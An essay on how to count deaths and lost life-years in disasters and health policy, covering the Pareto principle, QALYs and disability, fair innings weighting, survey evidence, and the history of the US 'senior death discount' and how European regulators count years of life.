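Hasman and Østerdal (2004), in *Equal Value of Life and the Pareto Principle*, proved that, under mild assumptions, this principle is incompatible with the principle that everyone is equally entitled to continued life. A simple example shows how such a conflict can arise. Ann and Ben will both die today unless they get treatment, and the hospital has three options:

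- **W:** Ann lives another 40 years. Ben dies without pain.
- **X:** Ben lives another 10 years. Ann dies.
- **Y:** Ann lives another year. Ben dies in pain.

Each option saves one life, so someone who gives all lives equal value, however long they last, will think that W is as good as X and X is as good as Y, which makes W as good as Y. But Ann prefers W to Y because she gets 40 years instead of one, and Ben prefers it because he avoids the pain. By the Pareto principle, W is therefore better than Y, which contradicts the claim that they are equally good.

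Hasman and Østerdal proved that a weaker, age-dependent version of equal value fails in the same way. The example suggests why, since Ann and Ben could be the same age. Hasman and Østerdal also showed that the conflict disappears if one relaxes transitivity, the requirement that if W is as good as X and X is as good as Y, W must be as good as Y.

Anyone who scores disasters with a number has to accept that if W and X have the same score, and X and Y have the same score, then W and Y do too. Suppose one event would kill 100 people this year and another would kill the same 100 people ten years from now. The death count is 100 in both cases, although every victim would prefer the second event. In life-years, the first event is worse by 1,000, or ten for each victim.

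The principle can also apply before anyone knows who will need help. Suppose 100 people face the same risks and must choose between two safety programmes. The first would save two of them, who would each live another month, and the second would save one, who would live another fifty years. Each person's expected gain is about 0.6 days under the first programme and six months under the second. All 100 would presumably choose the second, although it saves half as many lives. Regulators are often in this position because they set safety rules before anyone knows who the victims would be. The argument is weaker if people already know that their risks differ. An 85-year-old who could not benefit from the second programme would prefer the first.

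Life-years can conflict with the Pareto principle too, if people care about their health as well as how long they live. The median respondent in Oliver's survey would presumably prefer 45 years in full health to 50 with some pain, anxiety and difficulty moving around, but a plain count of years ranks the 50 years higher. Quality weights correct this but introduce a different problem.

### The problem with healthy life-years

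Suppose two people aged 40 each have 41.0 years left to live. One is in full health, and the other has a permanent disability with a quality weight of 0.80. Saving the first gains 41.0 QALYs, and saving the second gains 32.8. A programme that saves 100 people in full health gains 4,100 QALYs, while one that saves 120 people with the disability gains 3,936. The second programme ranks lower even though it saves more lives and more years of life.

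Harris (1987) argued in *QALYfying the value of life* that counting by QALYs puts disabled people in double jeopardy. A misfortune leaves a person disabled, and then the disability counts against them when they need treatment to stay alive.

Chappell replies that a QALY calculation counts only the gain from treatment, whatever the patient's condition beforehand. If a treatment would restore everybody to full health, severely disabled patients would tend to gain the most and so would come first. QALYs can also rank cataract operations above expensive treatment to prolong the lives of terminally ill people who are not otherwise disabled, so they do not disadvantage disabled people in general. But this does not help someone whose disability no treatment can remove, which is the case Harris was complaining about. Chappell accepts that such a patient may have lower priority, but he thinks the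 unfairness of the world is to blame, not the policy.

The weight may also be wrong. If someone who uses a wheelchair has a life as good as anyone else's, each of their years should count as 1.00. Chappell agrees that particular weights may exaggerate how bad a disability is, but he sees this as a fault in the numbers rather than the method. The weights are unreliable, given how widely the answers in Oliver's survey varied.

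One repair is to count every year saved as a full year, whatever the patient's health. *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* takes this approach. It rejects judgements about quality of life because they are likely to contain unjust biases, but defends saving more years and gives every year equal value. With that rule, the two 40-year-olds count the same. The cost appears when treatments differ in how well they leave people:

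| Treatment for a patient with a disability weighted 0.50 | QALYs gained | Years gained, each counted in full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 more years, still disabled | 5 | 10 |
| 10 more years in full health | 10 | 10 |
| 9 more years in full health | 9 | 9 |

If every year counts in full, a health service has no reason to pay more for the second treatment than for the first, although any patient who agreed with the weight would much prefer the second. The service would even choose the first treatment over the third, against the wishes of every such patient. The rule meant to protect disabled people can therefore give them worse treatment, and it conflicts with the Pareto principle. The rule also does nothing for people whose condition shortens their lives. If the disabled 40-year-old had 30 years left instead of 41, saving that person would still count for less.

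Another repair is to give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. To make the two 40-year-olds equal, an analyst would have to multiply the disabled person's gain by 1.25. But the correct multiplier depends on the disability, so a single figure would overcompensate some people and undercompensate others. If the analyst instead sets each multiplier to cancel the quality weight, the result is the same as counting every year in full, at least for treatments that only prolong life.

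Researchers can also change the survey question. In a person trade-off, respondents say how many people with one condition a health service would have to help to do as much good as helping a given number with another. Someone who believes in equal treatment can answer that saving ten disabled people is as good as saving ten others. Østerdal (2004), in *QALYs, person trade-offs, and the Pareto principle*, notes that a considerable literature favours this method and that the World Health Organization used a similar one for the disability weights in its DALYs. But the answers mix how bad a condition is with whom people want to help. A weight near 1.00 might mean that the condition is mild, or that respondents refused to give disabled people lower priority.

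### Measuring a disaster instead of choosing whom to save

According to Gaurke and colleagues, researchers introduced life-years in the late 1940s to measure harm, comparing the burden of diseases such as tuberculosis and hepatitis. People began using them to allocate treatment only when dialysis arrived. Gaurke and colleagues object to this later use, and several of their objections don't apply to measuring harm. A statistician who reports that a blackout took 6,100 years of life has not refused anyone a ventilator or broken a doctor's duty to a patient. Prediction errors also matter less. A doctor may be badly wrong about how long one patient will live, but such errors largely cancel out across thousands of victims, provided that the average takes their illnesses into account.

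Someone can also reject Chappell's choice of Alice and still accept his view of what she would lose. Perhaps the hospital should hold a lottery, so that all three patients have some chance of getting the drug. Without the drug, Alice would still lose twenty years and Brian five, and measuring the harm requires only this comparison. The deprivation account is about how bad a death is for the person who dies, so it applies just as well to disasters as to hospitals.

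Harris's argument now rests mainly on the comparison with murder. Killing an 85-year-old is plausibly as serious a wrong as killing a 25-year-old, but the seriousness of a wrong is different from the size of the victim's loss. Stealing a poor person's savings may be as serious a crime as stealing a larger sum from someone rich, even though the sums differ. There is a good case for counting people when judging how gravely someone has wronged others, but the comparison with murder gives no reason to ignore the years when measuring how much the victims lost.

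Harris also objects that a life-year is an abstraction that "fears nothing" and "hopes for nothing". That is true, but a death toll is also an abstraction, and both count what happened to particular people.

In one respect, equal counting works better for disasters than for hospitals, because people die only once but can be saved many times. Holm notes that it is hard to count how many times someone has saved a life. During a 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, people worked in shifts to pump air by hand into the lungs of patients who could not breathe. A single child was arguably saved several times a day, once by each person who took over.

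Holm's other criticism, which applies to both uses, is that even if all lives have equal value, we still don't know how large that value is compared with other harms. It cannot be infinite, or a thousand deaths would be no worse than one. An official who counts every death equally still has to decide how many serious injuries, or how much destroyed property, would be as bad as one death. California's law on AI catastrophes counts a serious injury the same as a death, and Harris's argument neither supports nor opposes that. DALYs measure deaths and injuries on the same scale, but the comparison is only as good as the disability weights.

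The disability objection holds up best. Suppose an event kills 100 disabled people aged 40 whose state of health has a weight of 0.80. An official report in QALYs would describe the disaster as a fifth smaller than if the victims had been in full health. The report would not deny anyone treatment, but the victims' families could reasonably find it insulting.

A report in DALYs would put the loss from the deaths at 4,100 whether or not the people who died were disabled. The problem returns if a regulator uses DALYs to decide what to prevent. Had the disabled people survived, they would each have lived with their disability for 41 years, adding 820 DALYs in total. Preventing their deaths would therefore reduce the population's total by only 3,280. A regulator can avoid this by leaving out the disability that people already had, but it has to choose to do so.

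Governments measure disasters partly to decide which ones to prevent, so measuring is hard to separate from choosing. A regulator that ranks risks by life-years and spends its budget accordingly will spend less on protecting old people. Sunstein's reply helps somewhat, because old people were once young and benefited from the same rule then, if it was already in force. The reply does not work for a ranking by QALYs, because someone disabled since birth never belonged to the group that the ranking favours.

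## Should people who have lived fewer years count for more?

Counting life-years already gives more weight to most young victims, because they have more years left to lose. The "fair innings" view, named after a turn at batting in cricket, adds a second reason to favour them. It holds that everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life, so people who have lived fewer years have a stronger claim to more.

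*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a case from the philosopher Greg Bognar. A hospital has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, aged 20 and 70. Either patient would live ten more years in good health with the drug, so treating either one saves one life and ten life-years. Fair innings favours the 20-year-old, who has had 50 fewer years of life.

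Young and old victims of a disaster rarely lose the same number of years, since a person of 20 usually has far more left than a person of 70. Fair innings and life-years therefore tend to rank deaths in the same order, but fair innings widens the gap between young and old. Someone who thinks that counting life-years already favours the young too much will like fair innings even less.

### From a threshold to a sliding scale

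In 1985, Harris described fair innings as a threshold age and suggested 70. On this view, people who die younger have missed part of a reasonable life, while those who reach 70 have had what they were entitled to, and any further years are a bonus. Everyone below the threshold has an equal claim, whether they are 20 or 69. Harris meant the rule only as a "counsel of despair", for cases where it is impossible to save everybody.

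He also saw a problem with it. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old need the same dialysis machine. Both are below the threshold, so under the rule a coin toss decides who gets it. But the 30-year-old can argue that, to her, 40 years looks like a fair innings. A 20-year-old could say the same about 30, and so on, with the threshold dropping each time until the rule is simply to save whoever is younger.

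Harris considered the reply that 40 years may be no closer to a full life than 30, just as a runner given four minutes to run a mile has no fairer a chance than one given three if most people need seven. He found this comparison only partly convincing, because people value each stage of life they live through as well as a complete life. That seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer a sliding scale.

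*QALYs and ageism* (Tsuchiya, 2000), which compares six arguments for favouring younger patients, describes two other threshold proposals with different justifications. Daniel Callahan would end life-saving treatment at some age between the late 70s and early 80s, because medicine can always delay death a little further at ever greater cost. Norman Daniels argues that a prudent person with a fixed amount of health care to spread over their lifetime would use it to reach a normal age. Both arguments are about how to spend a health budget, so they give little reason to count an old person's death for less when measuring a disaster.

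The economist Alan Williams replaced the threshold with weights. In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), he describes the feeling that anyone who misses a normal span of health "has been cheated", while anyone who exceeds it is living on borrowed time. He measured the span in healthy years over a whole lifetime, and gave each further healthy year less weight as the person's lifetime total rises.

Oliver used Williams's figures to calculate such weights. The fair innings for British men was 61 QALYs. A skilled professional aged 20 could expect a lifetime total of 66.0 QALYs, and one aged 80 could expect 73.9, having already survived the years in which others died. Dividing 61 by each total gives weights of 0.92 and 0.83, so a year in full health for the 20-year-old counts for only 12% more than one for the 80-year-old. Williams's method can widen the gap by raising the weights to a power that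 reflects how much a society dislikes inequality. A power of about six would make the younger person's year count double.

These weights are based on normal life expectancy, but a 20-year-old who is about to die without treatment will not get 66 QALYs. Tsuchiya notes that this is why the younger patient's weight should be above 1. If Bognar's two patients have always been in full health, their totals without the drug are 20 and 70 QALYs, which gives weights of 3.05 and 0.87. The younger patient's years then count three and a half times as much as the older patient's, instead of 12% more.

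Williams's method can favour an older person over a younger one. A 70-year-old whose health has had a quality weight of 0.50 since birth has had 35 QALYs, fewer than the 40 of a healthy 40-year-old, and would therefore come first. Past ill health thus strengthens a person's claim, which partly answers the complaint that QALYs put disabled people in double jeopardy.

Bognar's own version, from 2015, leaves out health and drops the threshold. Davies (2016), in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims*, explains that on Bognar's account each year a person has lived slightly weakens their claim to another. An older patient who would gain many more years can still take priority over a younger one, as can a larger group of older patients.

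### Taking the square root of a lifetime

Adler and colleagues put this kind of view into a formula. They start from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and apply it to each person's life as a whole. They convert everyone's lifetime well-being with a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, and then add up the results. The square root is a simple example. If every year of life is equally good, lifetime well-being is just the age at death, and the loss from a death is:

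√(age the person would have reached) − √(age at death)

In Bognar's case, ten more years are worth about 1.0 (√30 − √20) to the 20-year-old and 0.58 (√80 − √70) to the 70-year-old, so the younger patient's ten years count about 1.7 times as much. Five and a half years for the 20-year-old are worth as much as ten for the 70-year-old.

Suppose a disaster kills a 20-year-old who would have lived to 80 and a 70-year-old who would have lived to 85. Their losses are √80 − √20, or 4.47, and √85 − √70, or 0.85.

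The square root belongs to a family of functions that economists call Atkinson functions, in which a parameter, γ, sets how strongly the measure favours people with shorter lives. Setting γ to 0 gives a plain count of life-years, 0.5 gives the square root, and 1 gives the logarithm.

| Measure | Deaths at 70 equal to one death at 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Death count | 1 |
| Life-years (γ = 0) | 4.0 |
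| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 5.2 |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 7.1 |
| γ = 1.5 | 10.1 |
| γ = 3 | 36 |

The square root is a mild adjustment. Switching from deaths to life-years matters much more, but a high γ can outweigh both. Theory alone does not determine γ, so anyone who uses a weighting like this has to justify the value they choose. They also need to know how the lost years were divided between ages, which death records cannot reliably show for slow harms such as air pollution.

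When nobody yet knows who will die, the analyst can apply the function either to the length of life each person can expect, which Adler and colleagues call ex ante prioritarianism, or to the lengths of life people might have, which they call ex post. With the square root and the US life table, the ex ante approach values reducing a 25-year-old's risk of death about 6.2 times as much as the same reduction for an 80-year-old. The ratio is about 7.7 on the ex post approach, if everyone who survives lives exactly as long as the average for their age. Counting life-years gives a ratio of 5.9.

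Each approach has a serious flaw:

- **Ex post** can reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects. Suppose everybody could either live to exactly 50 or take an even chance of 20 or 81. The gamble gives each person an expected 50.5 years, but the average of √20 and √81 is 6.7, less than √50, which is 7.1.
- **Ex ante** can choose a policy that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose one person will live to 20 and another to 80. Tossing a coin to decide which of them lives to 19 and which to 79 gives each an expected 49 years. The ex ante score rises from 13.4 to 14.0, although one person will still die young and the total is two years lower.

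The ex post method is the natural one after a disaster, because the victims' ages at death are known. A regulator acting before a disaster would have to choose between the ex post and ex ante methods. Adler and colleagues prove that both methods favour the young by more than their extra years alone would justify.

The value of a statistical life does not reliably give more weight to people who have lived fewer years. It depends on what people would pay for safety, and a young person with a low income may pay less than an older, richer person, even though the older person has less to gain. In a simulation for the United States, Adler and colleagues found that the value of a statistical life rose steeply with income. A moderately concave prioritarian function gave priority to the young and made almost no distinction between rich and poor, which the researchers think matches what most people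 believe about saving lives.

### Newborns and the old age weights

A scale that gives more weight to people who have lived fewer years gives the most weight to newborns. With the square root, the death of a newborn who would have lived to 79 counts as 8.9, twice as much as a death at 20, although only about a third more years are lost. The logarithm cannot be used at all, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and one death at the moment of birth would outweigh any number of deaths at 20. The same happens whenever γ is above 1.

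Adler and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone in their model has already lived through at least one period of life. An analyst could instead add a constant to every lifetime, but the answer then depends on the constant. With the logarithm, a newborn's death is 3.2 times as bad as a death at 20 if the constant is one year, and 2.0 times as bad if it is ten years. People who accept Jeff McMahan's view that a newborn loses less by dying than an older child does would want an even lower ratio.

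The Global Burden of Disease study once used age weights that gave little value to the first years of life. The standard formula for the weight of a year lived at age *x* was:

0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*)

The weight is 0 at birth, peaks at 1.52 at age 25 and falls to 0.54 by age 80. Tsuchiya explains that the weights were meant to reflect harm to other people, rather than any idea of fair innings. Infants and very old people depend on the adults in between, so illness or death in early adulthood also harms others.

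A newborn's death still counted the most, because it also took away the heavily weighted years of adulthood. The formula, applied to the US life table without discounting, gives about 85 weighted years for a death at birth, 58 for a death at 25 and 4.5 for a death at 80. One death at 25 therefore counts as much as about 13 deaths at 80, more than twice the ratio in plain life-years.

Critics objected that a year of life should count the same whoever lives it, and that the weights valued people for their usefulness. The study's researchers dropped the weights in 2010, after consulting philosophers and economists, because they wanted the DALY to measure only lost health. This is a good precedent for leaving out fair innings weights too. An official report can give the unweighted total of life-years and the victims' ages, so that readers who think short lives deserve extra weight can add it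 themselves. If the report gives only a weighted total, readers who disagree with the weights cannot easily remove them.

### Is dying young unfair or only unlucky?

Rivlin (2000), in *Why the fair innings argument is not persuasive*, questions whether it makes sense to speak of a fair share in health care. He separates what is unfair from what is merely unfortunate, and points out that people who talk about a fair innings usually consider only the length of a life.

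Thébaut, Weil-Dubuc and Wittwer (2022), in *The Philosophical Justifications of the “Fair Innings Argument” and Related Controversies*, press the first point further, arguing that if every misfortune were an injustice, no society could meet the demands of justice. Defenders of fair innings therefore need a theory of why an early death is unjust. Thébaut and colleagues examine three candidates, which hold that everyone should have an equal opportunity for well-being, equal time to carry out their plans, or equal time to come to terms with dying. They find limits in all three. For example, people often change their plans as death approaches, so a plan made at 20 may be a poor guide to what someone of 70 still needs time for. Daniels came to doubt that justice requires a fair innings, because the belief that a good life must be long is only one view among many. He still thought a society could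 adopt the principle after a fair public debate.

The prioritarian version withstands this objection better than the others. A benefit could matter more when it goes to people who have had less, even if nobody treated them unjustly. The distinction between bad luck and injustice also matters less when a company's negligence causes a disaster, because the deaths are then not just bad luck. But that is as true of the old victims as of the young ones.

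Another objection is that no particular length of life is natural. *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* argues that if medicine can slow ageing, only medical progress will limit how long people live, and there will be no normal span against which to measure a fair innings. This is a much bigger problem for Harris's threshold of 70 than for a sliding scale, which doesn't need a normal span. If medicine allowed both victims in the earlier example to live to 100, one death at 20 would equal 3.4 deaths at 70 on the square-root scale, instead of 5.2, because the 70-year-old would lose many more years than before.

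Bognar has also acknowledged that age may only be a proxy for how good a person's life has been. People who favour a 20-year-old over a 70-year-old may be assuming that the older patient has also had more happiness and more opportunities, which is often false. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, notes that old people have had very different lives from one another, partly because of injustices of sex, race, class and disability. Someone who has spent 70 years in poverty and pain may have had less of what makes life good than a fortunate person of 40. Davies concludes that fairness cannot justify giving old people in general a low priority. He sees a limited role for age in the deaths of infants and children, who are always among the worst off.

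In theory, the remedy is to weight people by their lifetime well-being instead of their age. Williams did this for health, and in Adler and colleagues' model someone who was poor in the past has a stronger claim than someone of the same age who was rich. But death certificates don't record how good a life was. For a disaster with thousands of victims, age is probably an acceptable substitute if the old people who died were typical of their generation. If the disaster mainly killed old people in poor districts, weighting by age would understate an existing unfairness.

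Comparing people's whole lifetimes may also be a mistake. In his 2016 article, Davies discusses an example from Dennis McKerlie in which one group lives well while another suffers, and halfway through their lives they change places. Their lifetime totals are equal, yet the inequality in each half seems unjust. McKerlie therefore gives weight both to how well a life goes overall and to how badly off someone is at the time they need help.

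Davies argues that how badly off people are at the moment makes little difference when two people will both die without treatment, because they are equally badly off and priority depends on how their lifetimes compare. It does matter for injuries, since an 80-year-old left in severe pain by a chemical attack has a strong claim to relief, however long and happy their life has been. Fair innings weights are therefore easier to defend for the dead than for survivors.

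### What people choose when asked

Many surveys have found that people would rather save the young, and some have measured how strongly. In 1994 the economists Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney reported on surveys of 3,000 American households. The median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. If the 20-year-old has 60 years left and a 60-year-old has about 23, counting life-years would give a ratio of only 2.6. A ratio of seven corresponds to a γ of about 1.8. Olof Johansson-Stenman and colleagues (2011) found that people in rural Bangladesh also strongly preferred programmes that saved younger lives.

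These results alone do not show that people believe in fair innings. A respondent who prefers the 20-year-old may be thinking of the years that person has left, or of children who might lose a parent. A survey can isolate fair innings only if it holds the years gained constant, as Bognar's case does.

In *Fair Innings*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2025) asked 2,011 people in France to choose between a younger and an older patient. When both patients would gain the same number of years, between 41% and 56% of respondents chose the younger one, depending on the patients' ages, and about a third had no preference. The share choosing the younger patient was highest when the patients were 60 and 80. The researchers then used patients aged 40 and 60 and varied how many years the younger one would gain, while keeping the older one's gain at 20 years.

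| Years the 40-year-old would gain | Treat the 40-year-old | Treat the 60-year-old | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 49.7% | almost 15% | over a third |
| 20 | 41.4% | 23.7% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 53.6% | 28.8% |

Someone who cared only about life-years would treat the 40-year-old in the first case, have no preference in the second and treat the 60-year-old in the third. Only about 2% of the sample consistently answered this way. About a quarter consistently supported fair innings, though most of them switched to the older patient if that patient would gain enough. A fifth had no preference in any of these questions, as if they were counting deaths, and a tenth favoured the older patient even when both would gain equally. About a third fitted none of the patterns that the researchers classed as consistent.

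The first row is the most surprising. Treating the 40-year-old would produce lifetimes of 80 and 60 years, while treating the 60-year-old would produce 40 and 80. The first result is better whether years are counted equally or weighted, but half the respondents did not choose it. Some may have believed that nobody should choose between patients by age, whatever the consequences. Others may have been unsure, and the survey offered no "don't know" option.

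That ambiguity makes any estimate of γ uncertain. Adler and colleagues put the median at about 1.5, which would make one death at 20 equal to about ten deaths at 70. But to get this figure they had to count some of the people with no preference on each side. They also cite a survey of nearly 2,000 people in Ontario, in which almost half the answers implied a γ below 1 and almost half a γ above 3. For the deaths in the earlier example, those values give ratios of less than 7 and more than 36. The French median is close to the 1.8 implied by the American survey, but opinion is so divided that the agreement may be a coincidence, and a median describes few of the people surveyed.

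Answers also depend on the question. Oliver interviewed 50 people, mostly postgraduate students, and found that the rule they seemed to follow changed substantially from one medical choice to another. According to *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives*, a review, people's choices in hypothetical scenarios fitted fair innings best. Proportional shortfall, which ranks patients by the share of their remaining healthy years that they would lose, came second. Anyone who dies loses 100%, whatever their age, so for deaths this rule gives the same result as a headcount. It is close to Harris's claim that everyone who dies loses the rest of their life.

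People who discussed the question at length were more hostile to fair innings. The members of the public in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* firmly rejected it throughout, calling it arbitrary and unfair. Some said that people finally had time to begin their own projects when they retired. Participants were asked to decide who should get intensive care in a pandemic, which may have made refusing an old person more vivid than it is in an online questionnaire.

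Official bodies have disagreed as well. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, reports that the intensive care society for Australia and New Zealand, when choosing between patients with similar medical claims, gave priority to those who had lived through fewer stages of life. Canada's medical association and Pakistan's bioethics committee made similar suggestions. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected the principle, and the Spanish ministry said it violated equal human dignity. Thébaut and colleagues report that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) considered weighting health gains by age but dropped the idea, and that by 2022 no agency was giving priority to the young when assessing treatments.

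A survey can show whether a proposed weighting would strike most people as reasonable (the evidence suggests that none would), but not which view is correct. Respondents may also reject the facts they are asked to assume. Adler and colleagues suspect that some did not believe the years from 80 to 100 could be as good as those from 60 to 80. If so, part of the apparent support for fair innings is a judgement about quality of life. Choosing a patient is also a different task from judging how bad a disaster was. Someone who would toss a coin between a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old in hospital might still think that a fire in a school was worse than one in a nursing home.

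## What have regulators done when they had to choose?

American regulators valued old people's deaths less than other deaths until a public outcry made them stop in 2003. The White House has since issued guidance that agencies should not adjust the value of a death for age. In 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped assigning any monetary value to deaths from the main air pollutants. European air-quality officials and health services often count years of life instead of deaths, and have not faced a comparable outcry.

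### The "senior death discount"

The American dispute began with Clear Skies, President George W. Bush's plan to cut pollution from power plants. Such pollution kills mostly old people, so the plan's estimated benefits depended heavily on how EPA valued their deaths. In 2002 the agency published two estimates of those benefits. The main estimate was $93 billion, with each prevented death valued at $6.1 million regardless of age. The alternative was $11 billion, with each prevented death valued at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million, about 37% less, for people over 70.

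John Graham, who headed the White House office that reviews regulations, had urged this approach, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*. The 37% came from a 1982 British study by the economist Michael Jones-Lee, who told the *Miami Herald*, "I certainly wouldn't argue for my 1982 figure."

The age discount accounts for only part of the gap between the two estimates. If everyone saved had been over 70 and preventing deaths had been the plan's only benefit, cutting the value of a death from $6.1 million to $2.3 million would still have left about $35 billion. The alternative analysis also discounted future years and counted life-years, as the Center for Effective Government points out. It valued a year of life for people over 65 at $258,000, assuming they had ten years left. Much the same method gives about $158,000 a year for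 a 40-year-old with 41 years left whose death was valued at $3.7 million. Even after the discount, a year of an old person's life counted for more than a year of a younger person's. A uniform value per year would have reduced the value of old people's deaths further.

Clear Skies still passed a cost-benefit test with the discount, because its benefits of $11 billion were about twice its cost. The discount could have made a stricter, more expensive rule fail.

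EPA had just started a programme on environmental dangers to older people. EPA's *Public Listening Sessions* lists six meetings about it, from 3 April to 7 May 2003, and people used them to complain about what opponents were calling the "senior death discount". In Los Angeles, protesters wore stickers advertising the 37% discount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. An 80-year-old Texan sent the White House an angry letter, *Value of life for senior citizens* (Crawford, 2003). At the last meeting, in Baltimore, EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, gave in and announced, according to the magazine Reason, "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making."

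The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten defended EPA's discount on older people's lives by imagining a town that had to choose between rescuing its old people and rescuing its toddlers. The Center for Effective Government replied that a real fire chief would have enough pumps for both. That reply avoids the problem, because no country can afford every possible safety measure. But the example also misdescribes EPA's decision, which was how much to spend on protecting a mostly old population. Spending less would not have helped any toddlers. Sunstein's argument that everyone passes through each age is a better defence of the discount.

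### The White House guidance

After the outcry, Graham sent agencies a memorandum telling them to use the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for people of all ages. In it, he also warned that a simple value per statistical life-year (VSLY) could greatly understate the benefits of rules that mainly protect old people, according to another article from the Federalist Society.

Graham's superiors at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted the same position on 17 September 2003 in Circular A-4, the government's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. OMB called the evidence on age and the VSL "mixed" and told agencies not to adjust the VSL for age. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* adds that the circular recommends considering estimates in both units, with a larger VSLY for senior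 citizens, without specifying how much larger or who counts as a senior citizen.

Under the guidance, an agency using a VSL of $10 million could assign almost any value between $244,000 and $1 million to a year of life at age 80. *The Regulation Equation* (Weinhold 2006) reported that many people thought other steps in the circular still discounted older people's health.

President Joe Biden's OMB replaced the circular on 9 November 2023, and the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The White House (2025) then ordered OMB to restore the 2003 text, and OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

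The reversal affects life-year counts mainly by changing the discount rate. The 2023 version set a standard rate of 2%, while the 2003 version uses both 3% and 7%. In the US life table, one death at 25 means losing as many discounted life-years as 3.9 deaths at 80 at a 2% rate, 3.3 at 3%, and 2.1 at 7%. Counting life-years therefore gives results much closer to counting deaths when the rate is 7%.

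### Do older people pay less for safety?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) depends on what people would pay for safety, so whether it falls with age can't be settled by theory alone. Old people have fewer years to lose, but they often have more savings and fewer other uses for them. Young people have more years to lose but may be unable to borrow against their future earnings.

If the VSLY is constant, the amount people would pay should fall in proportion to their remaining years. It should be highest among the youngest adults and drop by 77% between ages 40 and 80, as remaining years fall from 41.0 to 9.4.

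Neither prediction fits the evidence well. Economists who compare the pay of dangerous and safe jobs usually find that the implied VSL rises in early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then declines. They can learn little about retired people from these data, but surveys can include them. Alan Krupnick and colleagues (2002) surveyed residents of Hamilton, Ontario, aged 40 to 75, and found that the amount people would pay to reduce their risk of death stayed about the same until 70 and was about 30% lower after that. Anna Alberini and colleagues (2004) compared Canadian and American answers and found only weak evidence of a decline, and only among people aged 70 or more. People with heart disease, lung disease or cancer would pay at least as much as healthy people, although many presumably had less time left.

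The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Workers in dangerous jobs accept a risk of dying in an accident this year, while survey questions are often about medical risks. Older workers also belong to a generation with different lifetime earnings, and an analyst can mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of age. Few surveys include many people over 80, the group that matters most when assessing air pollution.

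In 2007, EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, concluded that the economic literature did not clearly support either different values for adults of different ages or a constant VSLY. This has been the agency's main scientific reason for using one VSL. The economist Viscusi, who has produced much of the evidence from wages, likewise calls the senior discounts arbitrary in *A tale of the tails* (2024). But he thinks a VSLY can be useful for valuing small changes in life expectancy.

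This evidence counts against using a constant VSLY to predict what people would pay. It is still consistent with an 80-year-old losing fewer years than a 25-year-old, because what people would pay also depends on their wealth.

### EPA stops valuing deaths from air pollution

In its analysis of a combustion turbine rule published on 12 January 2026, EPA put no dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Under Biden, the agency had estimated that a proposed limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032. Newsday reported that the health benefits could reach $77 for every dollar spent.

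EPA now argues that figures like these gave the public "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said that not monetizing a health effect is different from not considering it. The agency plans to count tons of emissions until its models are good enough to resume monetizing health effects. *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, an explainer from Harvard's Salata Institute, objects that tons alone reveal almost nothing about health, which depends on how much pollution people are exposed to.

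EPA is right that the number of deaths is uncertain, and for slow harms like air pollution it may be unknowable. But that is a reason to publish a range, or to report life-years, which mortality data can establish more reliably. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* also disputes the agency's reasons. If a rule's costs have a dollar figure and its health benefits do not, someone comparing the two can easily treat the benefits as zero. That would change the result more than any choice between deaths and life-years. Outside economists still publish dollar estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, puts the air-pollution harm from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

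### Where officials count years

Regulators outside the United States have also treated old people's deaths differently. In 2000, Canada used a value of a statistical life (VSL) for people over 65 that was 25% lower than the one for younger people, and in 2001 the European Commission recommended a VSL that declines with age.

European air-quality appraisals have often valued life-years directly. In 2005, the European Commission's Clean Air for Europe programme reported results in both units. It estimated that fine particles had caused the loss of about 3.6 million life-years, or 348,000 early deaths, in the European Union in 2000. At the programme's median values of €52,000 per life-year and €980,000 per death, the harm comes to about €188 billion counted in life-years and €341 billion counted in deaths.

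The British government's advisers on air pollution preferred life-years because officials could use the total without knowing how many people had died early. In 2010 their committee estimated that particle pollution had taken 340,000 life-years in the UK in 2008, equivalent to about 29,000 deaths. The committee also thought that pollution might have contributed to as many as 200,000 deaths, each about two years early, with the same total loss of life-years.

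Health services count years because most treatments only postpone death or improve health. NICE, which advises England's National Health Service on what to fund, compares a treatment's cost with the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it gains. For two decades its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the government agreed to raise this to £25,000 to £35,000. A drug that gives a patient five more years at a quality weight of 0.80 gains four QALYs, so the new limit allows a cost of £100,000 to £140,000 before discounting. British transport officials count deaths instead, and value preventing each road death at about £2 million, whatever the victim's age.

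Since 2022, NICE has given extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with the most severe conditions, multiplying them by 1.2 or 1.7. A condition can qualify by taking away either a large number of healthy years or a large share of those the patient had left. Old people with a fatal illness can qualify under the second criterion but rarely under the first.

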